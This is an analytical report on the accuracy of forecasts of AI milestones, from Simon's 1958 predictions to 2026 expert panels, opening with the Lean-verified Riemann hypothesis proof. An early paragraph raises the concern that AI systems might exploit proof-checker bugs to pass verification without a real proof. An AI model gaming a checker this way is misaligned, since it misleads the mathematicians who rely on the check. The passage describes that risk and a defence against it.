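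Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code. The version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Nobody could have refereed that by hand, but checking the Lean code took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

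- The statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
- Several independent checkers accepted every step.

The third condition guards against code that gives "zeta function" an easier meaning. To rule this out, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared all 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. The fourth condition had become more important during 2026. Breitner recounts that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and the other checkers, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had never seen one do so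 unless someone had asked it to. He responded with a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics. It accepted the Riemann proof as well.

The same code proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both results and found that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version that also passed the check. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

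The Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians are more certain of this than of most published theorems, but they don't yet understand why it is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI models, and it still takes thirteen intermediate claims from the Lean code without proving them in ordinary language.

### How much the mathematicians did

Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. He had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student. He saw that two quite different ideas might combine and guided Claude to a setting where they could. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The work took about six weeks, from early October to 16 November. Some of it was in areas he doesn't know well, and he announced the proof before he had mastered it.

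It is hard to say what Claude would have done without Alpöge. It had failed at the same problem in August, but OpenAI published one of the ideas behind the proof only in October, and the model may have improved too, so the earlier failure doesn't show how much he contributed. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the most successful person at getting new theorems out of AI, and suspects this is due both to his skill and to his access to better models and more computing power. If skill matters that much, AI systems aren't yet doing this work by themselves.

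The 2023 task allows a person to supply only a list of problems. The Riemann proof clearly doesn't qualify, because it involved weeks of guidance, and neither does the class-group result, which Pagano guided. The Navier–Stokes case is less clear, but it can't count as a solution without human input because there is a dispute over whose ideas OpenAI used. The milestone therefore has no settled date under a strict reading.

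The task is easier than it sounds, though, because the system can fail on nearly the whole list. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, repeats a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions that it had published by the summer, and finds the figure plausible. If each problem had an independent 2% chance, a list of 100 would yield at least one solution

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of the time. Those problems were probably easier on average than the Millennium problems, and the rumour doesn't reveal how much people helped. But it suggests that a lab could meet the condition fairly soon just by trying a long list and leaving the system alone.

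The publishable-theorems milestone from 2016 is harder to meet. Grace and colleagues asked for a system that can "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". AI has clearly proved theorems of that quality. The closest a system has come to generating its own theorem is probably the August result, which Claude found while trying to prove something else. However, a person had set the original problem, and no journal's decision on the result is public.

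Whether AI does this routinely depends on the journal. Persiflage, replying to a reader who had heard that OpenAI had many unreleased results, agreed that AI can generate a huge number of theorems that a reasonable journal, but not necessarily a good or great one, would have published if people had written them. A 2% success rate wouldn't rule this out, because mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they try, and a person who published one paper a year in a top journal would count as doing so routinely. There is no public record of a system repeatedly choosing questions and proving results that meet a top journal's standard without a mathematician steering it. The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach this milestone in 2059, but at the current pace it could well happen in 2027.

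## The expected and actual orders compared as a whole

The 2016 respondents predicted dates for the two mathematics milestones that were decades too late, but they correctly put both near the end of the list. Across the whole list, they ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly by the loose dates and 58% by the strict dates, the latter hardly better than guessing. Both figures were calculated for this report, because the two people who graded the survey published their gradings in 2023, when most of the milestones had not yet been reached.

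### The gradings of 2023

Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and gave a range of 7 to 15 to allow for doubtful cases. He estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. Alexander counted 11, the same 10 plus the history essay. He found six forecasts too early and six too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

Zhang and colleagues were stricter and counted only two milestones from the 2016 survey, poker and Atari, as met by January 2022. They calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four, but that anything from one to seven would have been consistent with them.

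The choice between a strict and a loose reading matters even more by December 2026. The respondents' median forecasts put 21 of the 32 milestones before the end of that year. AI has reached 28 on the loose reading and 10 on the strict one, so the forecasts look too late overall on the loose reading and far too early on the strict one.

Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

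B = (1/32) × Σ (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability for a task, and *o* is 1 if AI met it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. He used the fixed-probabilities answers and checked them 5.5 years after the survey, which allowed a year for a lab to build something that had just become feasible. For each task, he took the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed. For example, respondents gave AI a 10% chance of meeting the Python code task within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he counted this as a 10% forecast. He judged that AI had met the task, so the forecast scored (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The essay task also counted as a 10% forecast, but he judged that AI had not met it, so the forecast scored 0.01.

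The average score was 0.21. It would have been worse if the respondents' timelines had all been 1.5 times longer (0.27) or 1.5 times shorter (0.29). Levermore first published a score of 0.19 but, according to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), later regraded StarCraft as unmet and the explanation of a machine's moves as met. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met, so the whole correction comes from the explanation task.

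One verdict could move the score so far because so few tasks determine it. Six tasks that he counted as met had forecasts of 10%, and they contribute 71% of the total penalty. This is partly due to his rounding, as he acknowledged. A task with a 10% chance after 5 years and 50% after 10 probably had a little more than a 10% chance at 5.5 years.

### What a shuffle can show

To test whether the respondents knew which tasks were easier, Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks. The score rose to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did know. But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and another shuffle could have given a higher or lower score.

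His table has enough detail to work out what every possible shuffle would give. It has 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%, and ten tasks that he counted as met. A 10% forecast that lands on a random task costs on average

(10/32) × 0.9² + (22/32) × 0.1² = 0.26

A 50% forecast always costs 0.25, and the 90% forecast costs 0.56 on average. The average score over all shuffles is therefore

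(24 × 0.26 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.56) / 32 ≈ 0.27

The shuffle that scored 0.31 was unlucky, since only about one in six does that badly or worse. About one in nine matches or beats the respondents' 0.21. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine tasks out of 32) would have scored 0.22 without ranking them. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the respondents knew something about the order, though they may well have.

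Levermore nevertheless noticed that AI had moved faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

### The 2022 answers

Alexander wrote that he would have been in awe of the 2016 respondents if the 2022 survey had not followed. He counted nine milestones that AI had met by 2023, and the 2022 forecasts were too late for all nine. The 2022 respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being met so soon.

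Programs had already done some of the nine tasks before the survey. They had played poker at the required level in 2019, grouped unfamiliar images in 2021 and written simple Python by early 2022, yet the respondents predicted that these tasks were still three to five years away. One could object that the question was misleading, because people who see a task on a survey about the future may assume that nobody has done it, or that they have misunderstood the wording.

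Alexander answered this with the five milestones that his judges credited to ChatGPT: answering the three kinds of question, sorting lists and explaining a machine's moves. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey closed, so these milestones had not yet been reached when the respondents answered. The median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the same episode, together with the essay and GPT-4, as an example of how AI progress surprises experts.

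The ChatGPT comparison counts less against the experts if the task descriptions are read strictly, because ChatGPT did not meet every condition for three of the five tasks. Someone who took every condition seriously could reasonably have expected those tasks to take years. The poker and Python predictions are harder to defend, because AI had met even the strict conditions for those tasks before the survey opened.

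Alexander also compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to do the tasks with the order in which it did them, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation. One reason is that the 2022 medians barely rank the tasks. In his table, 16 of the 32 tasks, including laundry, translation, poker and the Putnam, are exactly five years away, which makes a low correlation almost inevitable. It was also early to judge, since by his count AI had not yet done 23 of the tasks, and their actual order was unknown.

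### The same distance whenever the question comes

Alexander suggested, based on the two surveys, that "six years" may be what people say about a problem that sounds hard but possible. This resembles the old joke that fusion power is always 30 years away, and Charles Platt observed something similar about forecasts of transformative AI. If Alexander is right, people would say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. If AI then solved the problem in 2023, the first group would look prescient and the second foolish, though both reasoned in the same way.

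If respondents always expected milestones to be the same number of years away, each predicted date would move back by as many years as had passed between the surveys. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved back three years. Alexander concluded that the respondents were about halfway between keeping their dates fixed and keeping the distance fixed.

That average combines several kinds of change. For seven tasks, the forecast was at least as long in 2022 as in 2016. These include the 5 km race, which stayed at ten years, and poker, which went from three years to five even though it had been solved in between. For eight others, including LEGO, transcription and reading aloud, respondents updated from one round number to another, from exactly ten years to exactly five, which moved the predicted dates by only one year. The predicted dates for five tasks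 moved earlier, with the novel and the two mathematics milestones moving by 14 to 29 years.

The habit is real but far from universal, and it is hard to distinguish from sensible caution when a task remains unsolved. If nobody has made much progress on a running robot in six years, "ten years" can be a fair answer at both the start and the end of that period, though not for a task AI has already done.

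Experts predicted that Angry Birds would be the first milestone reached in the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys, each time a few years away. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that its median predicted date had moved from 2020 to 2022, while 13 of the 18 repeated milestones had moved earlier.

The predicted dates changed again after ChatGPT was released. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average time remaining until the predicted dates fell by over two years. But of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey, 15 still had later dates than respondents had given then.

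In the fixed-probabilities answers, the predictions for only seven of the 32 tasks changed by a statistically significant amount. All seven moved earlier, and most involved language, such as transcription, two of the question tasks and the best-seller. The 2023 respondents put Python code first and the essay second, both of which AI had already done by then. Angry Birds was third, and poker was still fifth.

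### Images and the physics of a virtual world

A full comparison needs dates for four more milestones from the 2016 list, three about images and one about physics.

| Milestone | Median after 2016 | Loose date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 7.4 years (2023) | June 2021 | June 2021 |
| Recognise an object after one labelled picture | 9.4 years (2025) | May 2022 | Not yet reached |
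| Turn a short video into one from a very different angle | 11.6 years (2028) | March 2020 | October 2023 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 14.8 years (2031) | May 2020 | Not yet reached |

In the grouping task, a system learns from labelled pictures of some kinds of object and then has to sort pictures of other kinds. In the usual test, the system trains on 882 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sorts pictures from 30 others. In June 2021, Zhun Zhong and colleagues reported about 91% accuracy. Their system was given the number of groups in advance, but the milestone requires only that it group the pictures "correctly", so June 2021 can serve as both dates.

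The survey's example for the second task is a system that sees one picture of a platypus and can then spot platypuses in nature photographs. In May 2022, Google's OWL-ViT could use one picture of an object to find similar objects in other scenes, far more accurately than earlier systems. But it had learned from a huge number of captioned web images, which probably included platypuses. Nobody seems to have compared such a system with people on objects new to both.

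For the video task, the breakthrough was a method called NeRF, published in March 2020. It trains a small neural network on a few dozen photographs of a scene to predict the colour and density at each point in space, and can then draw the scene from new camera positions. The survey's example is a walk through a house along a new path. In October 2023 the start-up Luma released a phone app that did nearly this, turning a filmed walk through a building into a smooth flight through it. October 2023 is a somewhat generous choice for the strict date, because nobody measured how far the new path could stray from the original. Alexander was unsure about this milestone too, dating it to 2021 in one table and listing it as unmet in another.

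Programs could extract equations of motion from clean measurements years before the survey. The virtual-world task is harder because the system has to choose what to measure and run its own experiments, for instance with a ball in a game engine. In May 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark presented a system that derived the equations governing a moving object from raw computer-generated video, but it ran no experiments. A current coding agent could very probably do that as well, though no public test seems to match the survey's wording of the task.

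### Six tasks, fifteen pairs

The simplest way to compare two orders is to count the pairs of tasks that they put in the same order. For example, the respondents expected Angry Birds first, followed by poker, laundry, Python code, the essay and the Putnam. These six tasks make 15 pairs.

By the strict dates, AI reached poker in July 2019, Python in February 2022, the essay in March 2023 and the Putnam in December 2025. The respondents expected these four in that order, which makes six correct pairs. Laundry and Angry Birds are still open. The respondents expected laundry after poker but before the other three, which adds one correct pair and three wrong ones. They expected Angry Birds before all four, which adds four wrong pairs. The pair of laundry and Angry Birds is undecided. In total, seven pairs are right, seven are wrong and one is undecided, which is the result one would expect from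 guessing.

The predictions do better with the loose dates. Laundry then counts as reached in August 2022, when the SpeedFolding robot's results came out. That puts it before the essay and the Putnam, as expected, and brings the count to nine pairs right and six wrong. Angry Birds is in five of the six wrong pairs.

These six tasks are a poor sample because they are well known for making a good story. Choosing other tasks can make the expected order look entirely right or entirely wrong. Poker, grouping images, Python, the essay, the new-angle video and the 5 km race came in exactly the expected order by strict date. Angry Birds, telephone banking, the essay, open-ended factual questions and the new-angle video came in exactly the reverse of the expected order by loose date.

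### All 32 milestones

The full list has 496 pairs of milestones. The count below uses the median predictions from Grace and colleagues and places every milestone AI has not reached after all those it has. It excludes pairs in which neither milestone has been reached, both have the same median, or both were reached in the same month. All the figures are this report's calculations.

| 2016 order compared with | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | Share right |
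|---|---|---|---|
| Loose dates, all milestones | 336 | 144 | 70% |
| Loose dates, without Angry Birds | 336 | 116 | 74% |
| Loose dates, only milestones reached | 277 | 91 | 75% |
| Strict dates, all milestones | 152 | 111 | 58% |
| Strict dates, only milestones reached | 35 | 10 | 78% |

The first row corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the 32 tasks were independent, a random order would get between 37% and 63% of the pairs right about 95% of the time. The loose result is above that range, so the respondents' order was better than chance. The strict result isn't clearly different from chance. So many milestones are still open under the strict reading that almost half of the pairs are undecided, which widens the range for a random order to between 31% and 69%.

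Even the loose result is less certain because the tasks aren't really independent. WebGPT alone set the loose dates for all three question tasks, and Whisper and ChatGPT set two dates each. The date of a single release could therefore determine the order of dozens of pairs.

By loose date, five tasks account for almost two-thirds of the 144 wrong pairs. Angry Birds is in 28 of them, the virtual-world equations in 21, the new-angle video in 19, LEGO in 17 and laundry in 15. Relative to the rest of the list, the respondents expected Angry Birds, LEGO and laundry too early, and the equations and the video too late.

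The Putnam is in only six wrong pairs, although the respondents' date was 24 years off. The novel is also in six, and the publishable theorems are in four. A forecast of 2029 would have put the Putnam in almost the same place as a forecast of 2050, because few tasks on the list have medians between those years. Comparing orders does not detect this kind of error, so a forecast that scores well here would still have badly misled someone who wanted to know when AI would affect mathematicians.

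### How much the choices matter

The strict and loose dates differ for some tasks because AI falls short of the milestone, and for others mostly because nobody has run the right test. A robot that folds clothes at half a shop employee's speed has not met the laundry milestone, while reading aloud and answering open-ended questions lack strict dates mostly for want of a test. The strict count treats both kinds of task as equally late, so it probably makes the respondents' predictions look less accurate than they were.

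The loose count has the opposite problem, because it dates each task from the first sign of the ability. Laundry, for example, is dated from a robot that took nearly two minutes per garment. If laundry is treated as still open and everything else keeps its loose date, the share of correct pairs drops from 70% to 67%. The dates for the new-angle video and the virtual-world equations are also debatable, since they come from early research results. Without those two tasks, the share rises to 75%. No single judgement changes the overall result, but applying a strict or a loose standard throughout leads to different conclusions about whether the predicted order beat chance.

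Sampling error alone could explain gaps of up to about two years between medians. By loose date, the respondents ordered 63% of the pairs correctly when the medians were two years apart or less, and 73% when they were further apart. Because more than a quarter of the widely separated pairs were still in the wrong order, sampling error can't explain most of the errors.

The open milestones could still change the result. If a robot assembled a large LEGO set next month, that task would stay near the end of the list because nearly everything else has already happened, but the order of some of the six pairs among the four tasks without a date on the loose reading would become known. On the strict reading, 231 pairs consist of two open tasks, and a few well-designed tests of current models could settle many of them.

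Later respondents had seen more of the evidence, so they may have ordered the remaining tasks better. The next table includes only tasks that had no loose date when the later survey began. The 2022 column uses the fixed-probabilities medians Alexander lists, and the 2023 column uses the order that Grace and colleagues published.

| Tasks still open | 2016 order | 2022 order | 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|
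| 17 tasks open in June 2022 | 85 of 127 (67%) | 65 of 103 (63%) | – |
| 12 tasks open in October 2023 | 29 of 59 (49%) | 23 of 44 (52%) | 35 of 59 (59%) |

The 2022 respondents had six more years of evidence but ordered the 17 open tasks no better than the 2016 respondents. Their order also distinguishes fewer pairs of tasks, because many of their medians were the same. The 2023 respondents did slightly better on the last 12 tasks, but with so few tasks, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

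None of the three surveys clearly beat guessing on those 12. This is partly because the comparison leaves out the easy contrasts between tasks that AI did early and tasks that it did late. Angry Birds also accounts for eight wrong pairs in every column. Even so, much of the 2016 order's apparent success came from separating the tasks that AI managed by 2023 from those that took longer. It did not help predict which of the remaining tasks would come next.

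## Forecasts by other groups, from 1958 to 2026

Forecasters who had little in common with the conference authors surveyed since 2016 have also misjudged which abilities would come first. In 1964 an American panel expected good machine translation in the 1970s, and expected household robots before newspapers printed at home. In 2022 people chosen for their forecasting record gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in 2025. The mistakes about order therefore can't be due only to who answered the conference surveys.

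### Four predictions with one deadline

In a November 1957 talk, published in 1958, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon presented four predictions he had made with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes three of them: within ten years, a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics valued. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about how programs behave.

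| Prediction for about 1967 | Nearest result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match | May 1997 |
| Important new theorem | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture | October 1996 |
| Music of aesthetic value | An audience took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing | 1997 |
| Psychology as programs | Most theories still take other forms | Not yet reached |

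Simon and Newell gave all four milestones the same deadline, so they predicted no order. According to these dates, three of the four arrived within about a year of each other, roughly 29 years late. This would suggest that Simon and Newell were right to think them similarly hard.

The theorem could have come two decades before the chess champion or three decades after it, depending on which result counts. In 1976 a computer checked well over a thousand cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but two mathematicians designed the proof. The program EQP found its proof without help in 1996, but people had posed the problem in the 1930s, so the program did not "discover" the theorem. The result that Claude found in August 2026 while attempting the Riemann hypothesis fits the forecast's wording better.

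According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman said at the time that it was irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without defining the terms. The chess prediction is the only one of the four with a clear test.

Simon came closer to predicting an order in 1960, when he discussed which work people would keep. He expected them to retain their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, points out that this discussion accompanied Simon's prediction that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, which people often quote as an example of early hype.

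Simon's twenty-year date was badly wrong, but his view of manual work has held up better than the 2016 respondents' view of laundry. He made an economic argument about where machines would have the smallest advantage over people, so he had to compare kinds of work, which the 2016 respondents never did.

### The RAND panel of 1964

The first large forecast to give a real order of milestones came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels of experts, one of them on automation, about the next fifty years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires separately and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds, so that they can learn from each other's reasons without the pressure of a meeting. In total, 82 people took part, and each panel returned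 about 15 questionnaires per round.

The method narrowed disagreement, but it could also move the dates by decades. For example, the science panel's median date for widespread use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 in successive rounds. Gordon and Helmer reworded the question between rounds, so some of the change probably came from panelists understanding it differently.

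The automation panel predicted dates for 25 events, which the report lists in order of median predicted date. Several are social changes, such as education becoming a respectable pastime. The table shows seven that concern what machines can do. The expected dates are ranges based on the years Gordon and Helmer give for neighbouring events and on their descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. The dates in the right-hand column are approximate.

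| Place among 25 | Event | Expected | First shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Look up legal information | 1974 to 1979 | 1973 |
| 10 | Translate with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | 2018 |
| 14 | Interpret medical symptoms | 1979 to 2000 | 1979 |
| 16 | Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and similar jobs | By 2000 | Not yet reached |
| 18 | Score above 150 on standard IQ tests | By 2000 | 2023 |
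| 21 | Automated highways and car autopilots | By 2010 | 2020 |
| 22 | Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | By 2010 | 1996 |

The legal database Lexis went on sale in 1973, slightly ahead of the forecast. Automated translation took about four decades longer than the panel expected. The science panel was even more optimistic. It placed automated translators fourth among its 31 breakthroughs and expected them soon after 1971. Two years after the RAND report, an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, as Muehlhauser recounts.

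The medical forecast was wrong in the other direction. Some panel members thought automated interpretation of symptoms would take longer than their colleagues expected, partly because bacteria keep adapting and doctors would have to keep revising the method. Yet one of the first successes, the program MYCIN, dealt with bacterial infections. In 1979, specialists who did not know which recommendations came from a machine rated MYCIN's drug choices for meningitis at least as highly as those of medical faculty at Stanford. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN, but the panel's wording did not require adoption.

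The date for the high-IQ machine is generous because it rests on a psychologist's report in March 2023 that ChatGPT had scored 155 on the verbal part of a standard IQ test, which has no diagrams. The date for car autopilots is also generous. It is when Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, but the panel also had automated highways in mind.

These seven events form 21 pairs, of which 13 (62%) came in the expected order, or 14 (67%) if robot vacuum cleaners, which became popular after 2002, count as household robots. Both figures are close to the 70% that the 2016 respondents got right by loose dates, though seven events are too few for a firm comparison. Four of the eight wrong pairs involve the newspaper, which the panel expected after translation, household robots, a machine of very high intelligence and self-driving cars. Anyone with a printer and an internet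 connection could print one by 1996.

RAND's own short review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists automated translators among the forecasts that came true. That is fair if the question is whether they eventually arrived, but it doesn't show that the panel expected translation before several things that actually came decades before it.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) later used the same method to survey experts within the AI field. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, they listed hypothetical AI products and asked when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. Most other forecasts, including the surveys since 2016, leave unclear which of these dates they mean. A robot that folds one shirt in a laboratory comes years before one that a laundry can buy. This gap differs between products,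 so a list sorted by prototype date can have a different order from the same list sorted by sale date.

Firschein and colleagues also reproduced a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists about machines with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected such machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The last group was right that they would not arrive within 50 years, but the poll covered intelligence as a whole, so it gives no predicted order for individual abilities.

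### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Just over half were superforecasters, people whose earlier forecasts, mostly about politics and economics, had been unusually accurate. Most of the others were specialists in particular risks, including AI. Participants had months to discuss their answers and could earn money for accuracy and good arguments, whereas the conference authors spent a few minutes on a questionnaire.

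The tournament's forecasters still underestimated AI. The tournament asked about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and about three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the results AI had achieved by the summer of 2025.

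| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results came sooner than most participants expected. Reading comprehension surprised both groups least and the olympiad surprised them most. Respondents to the 2016 survey erred in the same direction when they put the Putnam near the end of the list. The four percentages don't cleanly rank the abilities, though, because they depend on how high AI systems happened to score on each benchmark as well as on what participants thought of the ability.

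Both groups were wrong, but the specialists were closer. They gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and their median date for it was 2030, against the superforecasters' 2035. The groups' Brier scores differed less, at about 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, and both were far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Across all of the tournament's short-term questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

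On a similar question about the Putnam, the conference authors surveyed that year were more accurate than either group, though perhaps only by luck. Their fixed-probabilities median was 2027. Still, a good general forecasting record and months of argument did not lead to a more accurate date for competition mathematics.

### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to predict the year-end values of several measures. It recruited the 421 participants mostly through social media and its newsletter, and Epoch AI helped analyse their answers. 73% of participants said they had some professional or academic experience of AI. They expected rapid progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

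The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench is METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, scored so that 1 is the level of human experts. The other four are scored by the percentage of tasks solved. They cover real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), security contests (Cybench), simple computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). The last column shows the actual gain over the year divided by the gain the median forecaster expected.

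| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |

AI improved faster than expected at security and computer use, and more slowly at software engineering. The forecasts for machine learning research and mathematics were almost exactly right. The mathematics forecast was closer than the tournament's, but many forecasters could take into account that OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% in December 2024. They had to predict a further rise of about 17 points. The RE-Bench figure is also less exact than it looks, because the final score covers only five of the seven tasks and some of the strongest models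 had not been tested.

When the four percentage benchmarks are ranked by end-of-year score, the forecasters got five of the six pairs in the right order. They got one pair wrong, expecting SWE-bench to finish 26 points above Cybench when it finished about one point below. The 2016 respondents did much worse over a decade, but the comparison favors the later forecasters, who were predicting only a year ahead and already knew how far AI had come on each benchmark. Scores on different benchmarks also have no common scale.

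The survey offers little evidence on whether general forecasting skill helps. Epoch AI mentions that Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third and that Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top general forecasters, came 14th, but two people are too few to represent their groups. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

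Forecasts about the use of AI were worse than those about benchmarks. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

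### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and members of the public. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked about the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert gave AI about a 60% chance of solving one or substantially helping to do so by 2040. A little over a year later, AI did a large part of the work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

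The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

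The small size of the test partly explains the size of that jump. According to a comment beneath the institute's article, the relevant set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast of 14% meant about two problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 only about one time in 20. The experts therefore very probably underestimated the model, but the test is too small to show by how much.

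The same thing happened even faster in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel forecast the length of software task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the longest time found by METR, which runs the test, was 1.5 hours. The forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

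| Group | Longest time by the end of 2026 | Year of reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the other two groups' forecasts. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. METR has found that the length of task AI can do has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, although it measured that trend at a lower standard of reliability. At that pace, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027, before any of the three groups expected.

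The panel's forecasts put a long gap between eight-hour software tasks and artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected this to happen around 2050 if it did. That is 20 years after their date for eight-hour software tasks. The superforecasters' gap was 19 years, from 2028 to 2047.

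Some gap between the two dates is reasonable, since software is one occupation among hundreds. But the gap between the conference authors' forecasts for all tasks and all occupations depended heavily on how the questions were worded, and the panel's gap may too. If the panel's date for eight-hour tasks is several years too late, its later date could be right only if the actual gap is longer than the panel predicted.

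The superforecasters have no consistent advantage over the experts on this panel. When the two groups disagreed in the fourth wave, the experts tended to predict more progress, as they had in the tournament. By the eighth wave, the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both long software tasks and general intelligence. A result nearly settled only one forecast within weeks, and the two groups' predictions for it differed by six minutes.

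### Dangerous capabilities and precursor tasks

The expected order has practical consequences when one of the abilities is dangerous. A company can't safely wait for a model to help someone make a biological weapon before it adds protections. It can instead test for a precursor task, an easier task that models should manage before the dangerous one, and treat success as a warning. The time available to respond is

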